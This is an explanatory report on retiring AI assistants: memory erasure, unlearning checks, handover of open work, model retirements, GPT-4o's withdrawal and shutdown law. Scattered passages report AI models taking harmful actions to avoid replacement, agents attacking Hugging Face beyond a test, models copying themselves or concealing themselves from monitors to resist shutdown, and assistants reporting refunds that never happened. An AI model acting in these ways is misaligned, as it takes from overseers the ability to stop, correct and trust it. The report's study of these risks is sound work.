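Organisations often handle erasure requests badly. In 2025, 32 European regulators examined how 764 organisations dealt with erasure, according to IDPC's *Information and Data Protection Commissioner welcomes publication* (2026), an announcement from Malta's regulator. TechGDPR's *Data protection digest 3-17 Feb 2026* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the findings, reports that many regulators were concerned about missing or incomplete procedures. Some organisations found it difficult to weigh erasure against other rights.

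The retailer can avoid most of the conflict by storing what the assistant did separately from what customers told it. For each refund, an audit record needs the complaint number, the amount, the time, the policy and model versions, and the reason in a fixed category such as "damaged item". The retailer can keep Ana's own words in a separate store with a short time limit. When she asks for erasure, the retailer deletes those words and everything the assistant wrote based on them, but keeps the payment record for as long as the law requires.

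Spain's data protection authority recommends a similar division in its 2026 guidance on AI agents. APD's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output* reports that the authority wants agents to keep the organisation's memory apart from users' memory. The authority also wants personal data to be traceable through prompts and other intermediate steps, because otherwise nobody can fully answer an erasure request. The law firm Freshfields' account of the same guidance, *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR*, also lists strict limits on how long memory lasts.

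Several other methods reduce what the retailer has to keep:

- **Redaction.** The retailer removes names and personal details from a log but keeps the sequence of tool calls.
- **Codes instead of names.** A separate table links each code to a customer, and few people can read it. The coded log is still personal data as long as someone can make the link.
- **A key for each customer.** The retailer encrypts Ana's entries with her own key and destroys it when she asks for erasure. The log keeps its order and number of entries, but her words become unreadable. The summaries need the same treatment.
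- **Restricted archives.** If Ana disputes a refund, the retailer keeps the relevant emails where only the staff handling the dispute can read them, and sets a date for deletion.
- **Not collecting the data.** If the assistant never saves why a customer needs the money, nobody has to erase it.

The retailer should also record the deletion, including the request number, the date, the places it checked, and any data it kept with the legal reason for keeping it. The record shouldn't repeat the deleted text. Chakraborttii and colleagues' system produces a digitally signed record of each deletion, but the signature doesn't prove that every copy is gone.

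Soft revocation doesn't satisfy an erasure request, because the data stays in the store. It suits outdated policies, since an auditor should be able to look up what the refund policy was in January. But if Ana asks for her personal details to be erased, nobody should be able to retrieve what the assistant knew about her in March. *LEDGER* (2026), a proposed memory system, has an explicit rule that it never returns a fact a user has asked it to forget, even in answer to a question about the past.

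Data held by suppliers is harder to control. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a supplier that processes data for the retailer must delete or return it, as the retailer chooses, when the service ends, unless a law requires the supplier to keep it. But *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that a supplier's confirmation doesn't verify that the data is gone. NAVEX's *A closer look at Spain's agentic AI and data protection guidance* reports that the Spanish authority advises using components such as language models under terms that prevent them from keeping any logs. The retailer has to agree to such terms before customers start using the assistant.

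### Checking whether a memory is gone

The retailer's easiest check is to ask the assistant about Ana. A correct answer shows that the deletion failed, but a wrong answer or no answer is much weaker evidence that it worked.

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) stored a made-up secret in a small model's memory, had software write a summary, and deleted the original record. A single direct question then recovered the secret in about two-thirds of cases. The question never recovered it in a matching set-up that had never contained the secret, so the model wasn't guessing. The summary was an exact copy of the text, which makes recovery easier than it would be from a looser summary. But in another test, three models rebuilt a code in 62% to 99% of cases when only its separate parts and a rule for joining them remained.

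When an assistant fails to answer a question about deleted information, its search may have missed surviving evidence. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, wrote 456 secrets into long conversations and surrounded each with messages that revealed it only in combination. For Ana, such messages might mention a late rent payment, a returned work laptop and an appointment at a job centre. In the simplest memory system, deleting the direct statement reduced correct answers from more than 90% to between 57% and 60% when models relied on the system's own search. When the researchers gave the same models all the surviving evidence, they answered correctly at least 96% of the time. Even after a model had picked ten more messages to delete, models given all the remaining evidence were still right 39% to 76% of the time across five memory designs. The researchers gave every secret a trail of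 clues, so ordinary details may leave much less evidence behind.

*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested forgetting on request more broadly and also found that it works poorly. Simulated users made 135 requests in plain language, such as asking an assistant to forget a home address. To pass, a system had to store the fact, forget it when asked, keep unrelated memories, remain able to learn similar facts, and resist attempts to extract the old one. None of the six memory systems passed on more than 1.5% of the requests, and most passed on none. They either left the fact recoverable or deleted far too much. The retailer's staff should therefore delete Ana's records directly rather than rely on telling the assistant to forget her.

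Direct deletion works much better when software knows which copies exist. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, found that deleting only the original record left a secret recoverable from summaries in about 20% of cases. Rewriting, deleting or redacting the summaries reduced this to zero. Saleh and colleagues also recovered nothing after deleting or rebuilding every summary that drew on the deleted record. Both studies used unusual codes that are easy to search for, and Saleh and colleagues had a complete record of where each copy came from. A paraphrase of Ana's email would be harder to find, and a real store may have gaps in its records of where copies came from.

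Someone with access to the files can therefore check that the known copies are gone or unreadable. Ameur and colleagues, whose proofs for Linera are the strongest of these results, list three things no storage method can remove: what the model already knew, what other messages reveal, and what someone copied out of the system before the request.

### Forgetting in model weights

If the retailer trained a model on customers' emails and wants to keep using it, the reliable way to remove the influence of Ana's email is to start again from the original model and repeat the training without it. Deleting the email from the training file isn't enough. Unlearning methods are meant to achieve the same result with less computation by adjusting the trained model.

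Testers often judge unlearning by whether they can distinguish the deleted records from records the model never saw. A score of 0.5 means they do no better than chance, which they take as a sign that the model has forgotten. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) tried this test on models they had retrained without the deleted records. These models should have passed, but in one case the score was 0.257, so the test would have wrongly rejected the model. The comparison records came from a different kind of source than the deleted ones. When the researchers replaced them with records from the same source, the score moved to 0.523.

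They then judged three unlearning methods on a small language model, using a comparison that retraining had shown to be valid. A method had to make the deleted records indistinguishable, affect those records much more than others, and leave the model's general performance nearly intact. No version they tried met all three conditions, and some met the first only because they had damaged the whole model. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) reports a similar failure for eleven existing methods, none of which combined forgetting, good performance, low leakage and a result that an outsider could check. It proposes a method that does better by training the model to produce a signal that auditors can detect but that is hidden from ordinary users.

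An outsider who sees only a model's answers has difficulty verifying that it has forgotten something. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) showed, mainly with image classifiers, that a provider can change a model's answers enough to pass the usual tests while the model keeps what it learned. Checks of the model's internal activity caught most of these deceptions, but a retailer that rents its model usually can't run them.

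For weights, the retailer can verify the retraining process better than its result. It can keep a list of the training files, the date of the retraining and proof that the new model started from the original one. For the memory store, it can borrow the researchers' method of planting secrets. While the assistant is still working, an engineer sends a complaint from an invented customer that contains a unique code and waits for it to spread into summaries and backups. After the deletion, a colleague searches the raw files and restored backups for the code, and asks the replacement assistant about the customer. If the code turns up anywhere, the retailer has found a storage location missing from its list.

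## Handing over the work and the people who relied on it

Deleting the refunds assistant's memory removes the last of its software, but customers still have open complaints. Suppose there are 140, and the assistant has already promised refunds in 12 of them (illustrative figures). The employees who take over may not have decided a refund case in a year. The customer database also contains labels that the assistant wrote, such as "probable fraud", and an employee may treat one as established fact.

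### AI debris

*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) defines debris as the institutional, social and technical remains of an AI system that keep influencing an organisation after the system is gone. It describes six kinds of debris and gives a question for detecting each.

| Kind of debris | Question | In the refunds assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do people distrust the organisation even if the system never affected them? | Shoppers who read about the wrong refunds buy elsewhere |
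| Accountability | Can the organisation name who is responsible for repairs today? | Nobody owns the duplicate refunds from January |
| Capability | Could staff do the task competently without the system? | Newer employees have never judged a complaint |
| Data | Do records still contain the system's classifications? | "Probable fraud" labels on customers' accounts |
| Procedural | Does the workflow still assume the system's output? | The refund form has a required field for the assistant's score |
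| Equity | Do particular people still bear unresolved harm? | Customers whose valid complaints the assistant refused |

The distinctions are useful because each problem needs a different repair. If the assistant wrongly labelled a customer as a fraudster and refused a refund, removing the label corrects the record but doesn't pay the customer. Bringing back the old refund form doesn't teach anyone how to judge a complaint. Of everything the assistant leaves behind, the labels are the easiest to miss, and the retailer can find them only if each one shows who or what wrote it.

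Frimpong illustrates the idea with two systems, one that flagged benefit claims as possible fraud and one that scored job applicants. Neither was an assistant, and the evidence for one case is much better than for the other.

From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm on childcare benefit claims that treated dual nationality as a risk factor. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. Government reports that year showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation, although the authority had stopped using the algorithm about two years earlier. The case is solid evidence that harm can outlast a system, but weaker evidence of what the algorithm itself caused, because the inquiry judged the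 conduct of the whole authority.

Amazon's recruiting tool, developed between 2014 and 2017, learned from ten years of mostly male hires and marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Recruiters looked at its recommendations but didn't rely on them alone, and Amazon dropped the project when it couldn't reliably correct the bias. There is no independently verified account of how its recruiters worked afterwards, so the idea that the tool shaped their later habits is an inference, as Frimpong acknowledges.

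Frimpong also proposes a decommissioning protocol with 13 steps, numbered 0 to 12. The organisation defines what triggers the withdrawal, preserves the system's outputs and decision logs, compares the system's intended use with its actual use, and reviews incidents and near misses. It then looks for each kind of debris. Later, it lets affected people challenge past decisions, names someone responsible for the remaining risk, makes the repairs, informs the public and archives the lessons.

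Frimpong reports no trial of the protocol, and the retailer would want to change two things. The responsible person appears only at step 9, but someone has to run the earlier steps. The protocol also deals mostly with past decisions. The retailer has 140 customers waiting this week, but a replacement plan appears only among the evidence for step 10.

Frimpong raises a harder problem with the protocol. It asks an organisation to document its own failures and name who must answer for them, and an opponent could use those documents in court. A candid company would take on a legal risk that its competitors avoid. Frimpong therefore doesn't expect voluntary adoption to spread far, and suggests that large buyers or regulators require the protocol and that the law give some protection to people who report in good faith, as it does for incident reports in aviation.

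### Handing over the open complaints

The first step in the handover should be to make one employee responsible for the open complaints from the moment the assistant stops. That employee should have the authority to pay refunds and enough time to do the work.

That employee needs a list of unfinished tasks. The assistant shouldn't be the only source for it, since an assistant can report refunds that never happened. An engineer can build the list from the mailbox, the order records and the payment ledger. In this made-up extract, the kettle's owner has received a promise but no money:

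| Complaint | What the assistant told the customer | Money | Next step | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle, $120 | The refund is on its way | Reservation released, nothing paid | Review, and pay if valid | Today |
| Lamp, $30 | Nothing | Paid | Confirm by email and close | Tomorrow |
| Coat, $85 | No refund | None | Review again, because the assistant used an old policy | Three days |
| Headphones, $60 | An answer will come by Friday | None | Decide | Friday |

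The retailer should normally keep the promises the assistant made in its name, even those based on an outdated policy, because the customers couldn't have known it was outdated. It can make exceptions for obvious fraud. Searching the sent mail for phrases such as "on its way" will find many of the promises, though someone still has to read the messages.

The work then passes to a replacement assistant or to staff with a manual procedure. Writing the procedure is easier than staffing it. Suppose an employee who processes refunds regularly needs three minutes for each one, and an employee who is out of practice needs six. Handling 20 refunds an hour then takes two out-of-practice employees instead of one practiced employee. The retailer will find the second person more easily if it has rehearsed the switch to manual work.

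When an assistant is shut down, customers with open complaints need to know who will answer them and when. Accountants need the exact time the assistant stopped paying refunds, and the owners of other assistants need to know that it will no longer accept requests. In an emergency, all of these notices are sent after the assistant has been stopped.

Before access ends, the retailer should export the open conversations, the decision log, the assistant's instructions and its test cases. The test cases are probably the most valuable, because the retailer can use them to check whatever replaces the assistant. The rules for memory determine which of customers' personal details the retailer may keep and what a successor may inherit.

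If nothing is urgent, the retailer can run the old and new arrangements side by side for a while. Only one of them may pay refunds. The other drafts decisions that nobody sends, and an employee compares the two. If they agree on all of n randomly chosen complaints, the retailer can be about 95% confident that they disagree in fewer than

3/n

of all complaints. Agreement on 30 complaints is therefore compatible with a disagreement rate of almost 10%, while agreement on 200 brings the limit down to 1.5%. Even then, both could be making the same mistake, especially if they use the same model.

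The retailer can't run the old and new assistants in parallel when the old one's judgment is in doubt or its model is no longer available. Instead, the retailer can test the replacement on old complaints for which employees have already agreed on the right answer.

### When the provider retires the model

An assistant can also end when nothing is wrong with it, because the provider retires the model it runs on. The provider's notice period then limits how long the handover can take. The published policies of Anthropic and OpenAI differ considerably:

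| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | At least 60 days, for publicly released models | At least six months |
| Specialised versions | No separate period | At least three months |
| Preview models | No separate period | Possibly as little as two weeks |
| Stated exceptions | None | Safety or compliance concerns |
| How deployers find out | Web page, and email to customers using the model through Anthropic's own interface | Web page, email and a shutdown date that software can read |

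Anthropic has recently given little more than its minimum notice before retiring a model. The five retirement notices with fixed dates that it issued in 2026 gave users 60 to 62 days. In 2025, it gave users of Claude Opus 3 just over six months. It also publishes a tentative earliest retirement date for each current model, usually about a year after release, which gives deployers some earlier warning.

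OpenAI gave exactly six months' notice for GPT-5. But on October 14, 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from its programming interface on January 14, 2027, three months later. One complaint on OpenAI's developer forum is that this shutdown comes "without required notice". OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in its published schedule. Unless one of the exceptions applies, developers are getting half the notice the policy promises.

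Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service set their own retirement dates for Claude, so a company that uses Claude through either platform has to check that platform's schedule. When OpenAI shuts down a model, the fine-tuned versions of it shut down too, so a retailer that has trained its own version loses it.

If the retailer spends 10 of its 60 days choosing a replacement, 20 testing it and 14 running it beside the old one, it has 16 days left for anything that goes wrong (illustrative figures). It could lose all 16 if the warning email goes to a manager who has left. A program can check OpenAI's shutdown dates every day, and Anthropic's customers can export a record of their usage by API key and model, which helps them find every assistant that depends on a retiring model.

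Sometimes a model is withdrawn without notice. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company said it would disable both for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). By July 1 the government was preparing to lift the controls (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). An assistant built on Fable 5 would have needed a fallback that could take over the same day and run for more than two weeks.

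### Keeping models after retirement

A provider can retire a model without destroying it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promises to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to record any preferences the model expresses about future models, but it doesn't promise to act on those preferences.

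Anthropic gives four reasons for caution when retiring models. In tests with fictional scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid being replaced when they had no other recourse. Some users value a particular model, and researchers still want to study old ones. The most speculative reason is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users can still choose it and developers can request access. After the model expressed an interest in sharing its "musings", the company gave it a newsletter for weekly essays, which staff review but don't edit.

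The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* states one objection in its headline. Anthropic concedes that a model's answers may depend on the setting of the interview and on the model's trust in the company, so they are weak evidence of what preferences, if any, the model has. That is a good reason for caution about the interviews, but it matters less for the weights, since storing them is cheap and deleting them is irreversible. Neither announcement includes a measurement of whether the interviews make models less likely to resist replacement.

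Others think Anthropic should do more. The company says it can't keep every model available because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. A reader commenting on the blog post *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* questions this because OpenAI offers about a hundred. But that doesn't show what offering them costs OpenAI, which is due to shut down dozens of models between December 2026 and April 2027.

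Preserved weights wouldn't keep the refunds assistant running, because the retailer can't send mail to a model in storage. They could help an auditor who wants to test how the model handles a disputed complaint, but only if Anthropic makes the model available again.

### GPT-4o and its users

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. It restored GPT-4o as an option within days, after protests. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on February 13. Organisations on business, enterprise and education plans could keep using it until April 3 in custom assistants they had built in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Existing conversations moved to newer models.

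OpenAI (2026) said it had brought back GPT-4o because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. By January, it said, newer models had improved in these respects, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. These users got about two weeks' notice, because OpenAI's six-month minimum notice period applies to its programming interface and not to ChatGPT.

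Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts that protesters wrote on X under the hashtag #keep4o. The posts came from 381 accounts over nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. Posts that mentioned losing the choice of model were more likely to use the language of rights than other posts (28% against 15%). The share was 52% among posts with words such as "forced", but there were only 31 of those.

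The other study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), is larger but less finished. It covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, collected for the period from August 2025 to March 2026. Among the posts that made a specific demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain or take responsibility for its decisions, 42% wanted access to GPT-4o, 12% wanted a fairer transition, and 1% wanted compensation or similar redress. A language model, GPT-4o mini, classified the posts, and Wu hasn't finished checking its reliability. The only results so far come from a sample of 200 posts that one person and five models classified by the reasons users gave, so the figures for demands are still unchecked.

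Both studies covered only people who cared enough to post under a protest hashtag. They show what some users said they lost, but not how many ChatGPT users felt the same way or how the protesters fared in the longer term.

Researchers disagree about what the protest means. *Empathy Is Not What Changed (2026)*, a comparison of several GPT generations, interprets it as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgment about capability. That fits many of the posts but not all, since many mentioned work. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, a critic argues that the campaign was itself evidence of a fault, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they fought its retirement. If the critic is right, that supports retiring the model, but not abruptly, because a sudden ending is most likely to hurt strongly attached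 users.

Lai suggests archives, optional access to the old model, or ways to carry parts of the relationship over to its replacement. Few people will miss the refunds assistant, but a deployer whose assistant offers companionship or emotional support should give users time to save their conversations and tell them where to find human help.

### The Pentagon's withdrawal from Claude

A dispute between a provider and its customer can also end an assistant's deployment. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense asked Anthropic to remove some of the limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused, citing the risk of mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in February the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. The department gave itself about six months, until the end of August, to remove all of Anthropic's products. This account comes from *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*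 (Jeong, 2026), a Korean news report that draws on the BBC.

The department missed its deadline. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that in September officials were still working to move classified work to other models by October. The BBC reported on October 5 that the department had stopped using Claude. Jeong's report attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems, including the Maven platform, which used it to sort and analyse intelligence. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) puts the delay at more than a month and says nobody has explained it. The department has meanwhile expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI. If the reported cause is right, a list of every system that contained Claude would have helped the department. The retailer also needs such a list first when its provider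 retires a model.

Conflicting court rulings made planning harder. On August 28, a federal judge in California found the government's actions against Anthropic "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. In October, 17 former officials asked the court to reconsider, as Vincent reported in a later article. A contractor that stopped replacing Claude after the August ruling would have lost four weeks by the time the appeals court ruled.

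## What laws and standards require

The United States has no federal law about shutting down AI, so neither the Pentagon's withdrawal from Claude nor the export controls on Anthropic's models relied on one. Some other countries have such laws, which cover up to three duties: to be able to stop a system, to stop it in certain circumstances, and to retire it properly. One duty doesn't imply the others. For example, a retailer might have a working stop button but no duty to use it, or it might stop its assistant but leave the assistant's payment key valid for years.

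*The Law of Stop* compares 40 instruments that govern AI, including statutes, technical standards and companies' own frameworks. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or to be able to stop it:

| Law | Must the system be stoppable? | Who must stop what, and when |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if it is high-risk | Providers and deployers, when they have reason to suspect a breach or a risk |
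| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Not stated | Developers and providers repair, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and an authority can require a suspension or recall |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | A minister may recommend it | Developers, users and providers, when a government agency asks them to prevent imminent harm to life or body |
| Korea's Framework Act on AI | Not stated | Companies, when a minister orders them to end a violation |
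| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Not stated | Providers stop generating illegal content, and suspend the service if a regulator orders it |
| China's 2026 measures on human-like AI | Not stated | Providers limit or stop the service when they discover a major security threat |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Not stated | Providers revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled required content labels |

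Only the first three apply to a system in operation, while the others apply to a service or to someone's right to use it. Of the seven, China's 2026 measures contain the clearest retirement duty. Providers must set security requirements in advance for ending a service and tell users before it ends.

The same study examined 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. Of the 632 incidents where a stop was possible but something was missing, 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority to stop the system and 126 lacked the technical means. Agentic systems, however, mostly lacked the technical means. For a system like the refunds assistant, a requirement that it can be stopped may therefore matter more than a new power to order a stop.

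These figures are rough. The incidents come from a voluntary database, and a system that someone stops early may never cause a harm worth reporting. Two language models classified the incidents. The study's author checked 24 cases on which both models agreed and changed the classification in five.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's duties to stop a system apply mostly to high-risk systems, which include AI in certain regulated products and AI used for purposes such as hiring or credit scoring. The refunds assistant almost certainly isn't high-risk, but if the retailer also bought an assistant that ranks job applicants, that one would be.

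Article 14 requires the provider to build this assistant so that its overseers can use a stop button or something similar to make it "come to a halt in a safe state". The provider must also explain the oversight measures in the instructions. The Act doesn't define a safe state, so it is unclear whether queued rejection emails may still go out.

Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Under Article 26, a deployer with reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk, for example to people's fundamental rights, must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority. This duty is hard for the retailer to carry out well because the provider wrote the instructions and the retailer has no right to see how the provider tested the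 system.

The retailer could also become the provider unintentionally, by putting its own name on the assistant or substantially modifying it. It would then take on the provider's duties, even though another company still runs the model. That company must give reasonable technical access, but the Act ties this duty mainly to demonstrating compliance. The duty to act can therefore pass to the party less able to stop the system.

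National authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system within at most 15 working days. If an authority allowed all 15 days, for example, an assistant that ranks 100 applicants each working day would rank another 1,500. If the company doesn't act, the authority can take its own measures, but no authority has the power to use the stop button that Article 14 requires.

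The European Commission can also require the provider of a general-purpose model, the kind most assistants run on, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such an order could stop the refunds assistant even though it isn't high-risk.

Most of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026, including the Commission's power over models. The high-risk duties haven't started because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that entered into force on July 27, postponed them. The Act's amended *Article 113* starts them on December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, such as hiring. They start on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last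 updated in October 2026. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready, and by October only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared.

Until December 2027, the AI Act's high-risk rules don't require the retailer to suspend a hiring assistant that it believes is unfair, but employment and discrimination law may still give it good reason to do so.

### Guidance on stopping and retiring

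NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary and covers stopping and retiring AI systems in separate items. MANAGE 2.4 calls for mechanisms to override, disengage or deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and for people who know they are responsible for doing so. GOVERN 1.7 calls for procedures to decommission systems safely, without creating new risks. If the retailer could shut down the refunds assistant's harness within seconds, it would partly meet MANAGE 2.4. To meet GOVERN 1.7, it would still need a procedure for handling the payment key, the memory and the open complaints.

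According to *The Law of Stop*, MANAGE 2.4 is firmer than Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard because it calls for the mechanisms to be "in place and applied". Microsoft's standard calls for developers to describe how they would roll back a system or turn off features, which they could write without testing either procedure.

Australia's technical standard for government AI covers retirement in more detail, with statements 40 to 42 on planning, carrying out and documenting it. *Decommission*, the overview of these statements, applies them to the whole production system and treats retiring a model or dataset as a separate activity. Under statement 41, agencies must securely decommission or repurpose the computing resources dedicated to the system, including shared components. For AI agents, the Australian Government has added processes, memory, tools and logs, the four items that the retailer's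 inventory started from.

Agencies need to apply two of these instructions carefully. A shared component may have to keep running, as the payout worker did because it also served the delivery assistant. The addition for agents calls for agencies to remove or repurpose each agent's logs, but the overview treats detailed records as important. Moving the logs to a restricted archive would satisfy both.

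The standard is written for government agencies, and Australia had no binding AI statute as of July 2026. A private retailer could use the standard as a checklist, but data-protection law would still govern customer details in the assistant's memory.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would give the US government a power to stop AI systems. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers companies that meet three conditions:

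- They operate an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, or a product that incorporates one.
- They offer that system to others.
- They and their affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

The retailer wouldn't be covered, but the provider of its model might be. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules, which it would update every year. The rules would require covered companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

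The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. An order requires a "covered incident", of which there are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
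- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that nobody intended

The company would have to report an incident within 15 days. After an order, it would have to preserve the model and its operating data, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or similar means. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

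In the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors say that the bill addresses two recent events, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models. The text probably covers neither. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that the agents left the test once they reached another company's computers, but the model was still unreleased.

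The government stopped Anthropic's models because someone had shown how to bypass their safeguards, which doesn't clearly match any of the four kinds of incident. The models were also new in June 2026 and had earned nothing in 2025, so they couldn't have met the revenue condition if it applies to each model separately. The department could change the definitions of covered companies and systems by rule, but the bill doesn't give it the same power over the definition of an incident.

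Another objection is that a capable model may resist shutdown by copying itself, hiding its motives or disabling the switch, as Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes. The bill counts such interference as an incident but doesn't say how a company should stop a copy running on someone else's computers.

Gartner's *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI*, a consultancy's advice to large companies, warns that businesses' assistants would fail immediately if the government ordered a provider to withdraw the model they depend on. Gartner recommends software that can switch to another model, which the retailer would have to test beforehand. The bill tells the department to consider requiring providers to be able to move dependent operations to a backup, but doesn't make this compulsory.

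The bill isn't law. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress doesn't, the bill lapses in early January 2027 and someone has to reintroduce it. Lieu will then be better placed to promote it, because House Democrats take control of the chamber that month and have elected him caucus chair.

### Ending authority under private law

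In common-law countries, a person or company (the principal) that authorises someone to act for it (the agent) can usually end that authority at any time by telling the agent. This holds even if their contract promised a longer term, though the principal may then owe damages. If other people reasonably believe that the agent still has authority, the principal may have to honour what the agent promises them, under a rule called apparent authority.

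An AI assistant isn't a legal person, so these rules don't apply to it directly, but the retailer faces a similar problem. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. If the retailer decides at noon that the refunds assistant may no longer promise refunds, and the assistant promises one at 12:05, the customer can't know about the decision, so the retailer has to withdraw the assistant's mail token as well as its authority.

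Blycha and colleagues argue that existing negligence law may already require deployers to be able to revoke an agent's authority. They reason that published incidents have made it foreseeable that agents will exceed their instructions, so a responsible director couldn't approve an agent without a way to revoke its authority. This is a legal argument, not a court ruling. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, may test a related question for providers, since it alleges that the company developed and tested powerful models without adequate safeguards.

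They also propose registering each agent, linking it to a legally responsible person or company, and attaching a machine-readable contract that software evaluates as the agent acts. The design includes what they call a "legal kill switch", which ends the agent's authority. They acknowledge that the design is limited by participants outside the system and still needs empirical testing.

The retailer can get some of the same benefit from an ordinary contract that settles in advance what triggers a restriction, who must give notice, and how far each step goes. Its agreement with the payment company might include these terms, in which all figures are illustrative:

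| Trigger | Notice | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A reported refund is missing from the ledger | A named employee sends a verified request | Within five minutes, the key's limit falls from $200 to $50 |
| The fault remains after an hour | None needed | The key can't start new refunds |
| Either company suspects theft of the key | Immediate, with an explanation afterwards | The payment company refuses the key |
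| The retailer retires the assistant | 30 days | The key ends, unused reservations lapse, and the retailer gets a final list of payments |

The request must be verified because otherwise a stranger could halt refunds by impersonating the employee. The contract should also specify who pays for a mistaken stop. However, a small retailer may have to accept the payment company's standard terms, and no contract between the two companies takes away a customer's rights.

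### Where the rules are silent

The AI Act specifies whom providers and deployers must inform after a problem, but *The Law of Stop* points out that none of these duties requires anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running. The AI Kill Switch Act would improve on this by requiring confirmation and a government check, but both concern only whether the company carried out the order. A provider could truthfully confirm that it had shut down its model while the retailer's $120 kettle refund was still in a queue.

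None of the 40 instruments specifies the sequence in which to stop an agent's parts. None in force covers the servers a deployed agent runs on, their processors or the power supply. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with component suppliers, but these concern the information and access needed for compliance. They need not set out the companies' obligations to each other when the system has to stop.

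No instrument specifies who may restart a system, or on what evidence. *The Law of Stop* recommends that emergency orders give reasons, expire after a short time unless the authority shows that they are still necessary, and state the conditions for resuming. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no time limit and no conditions for resuming. Under its text, a company that had repaired its model could petition the department or go to court, but it wouldn't know in advance what it had to prove.

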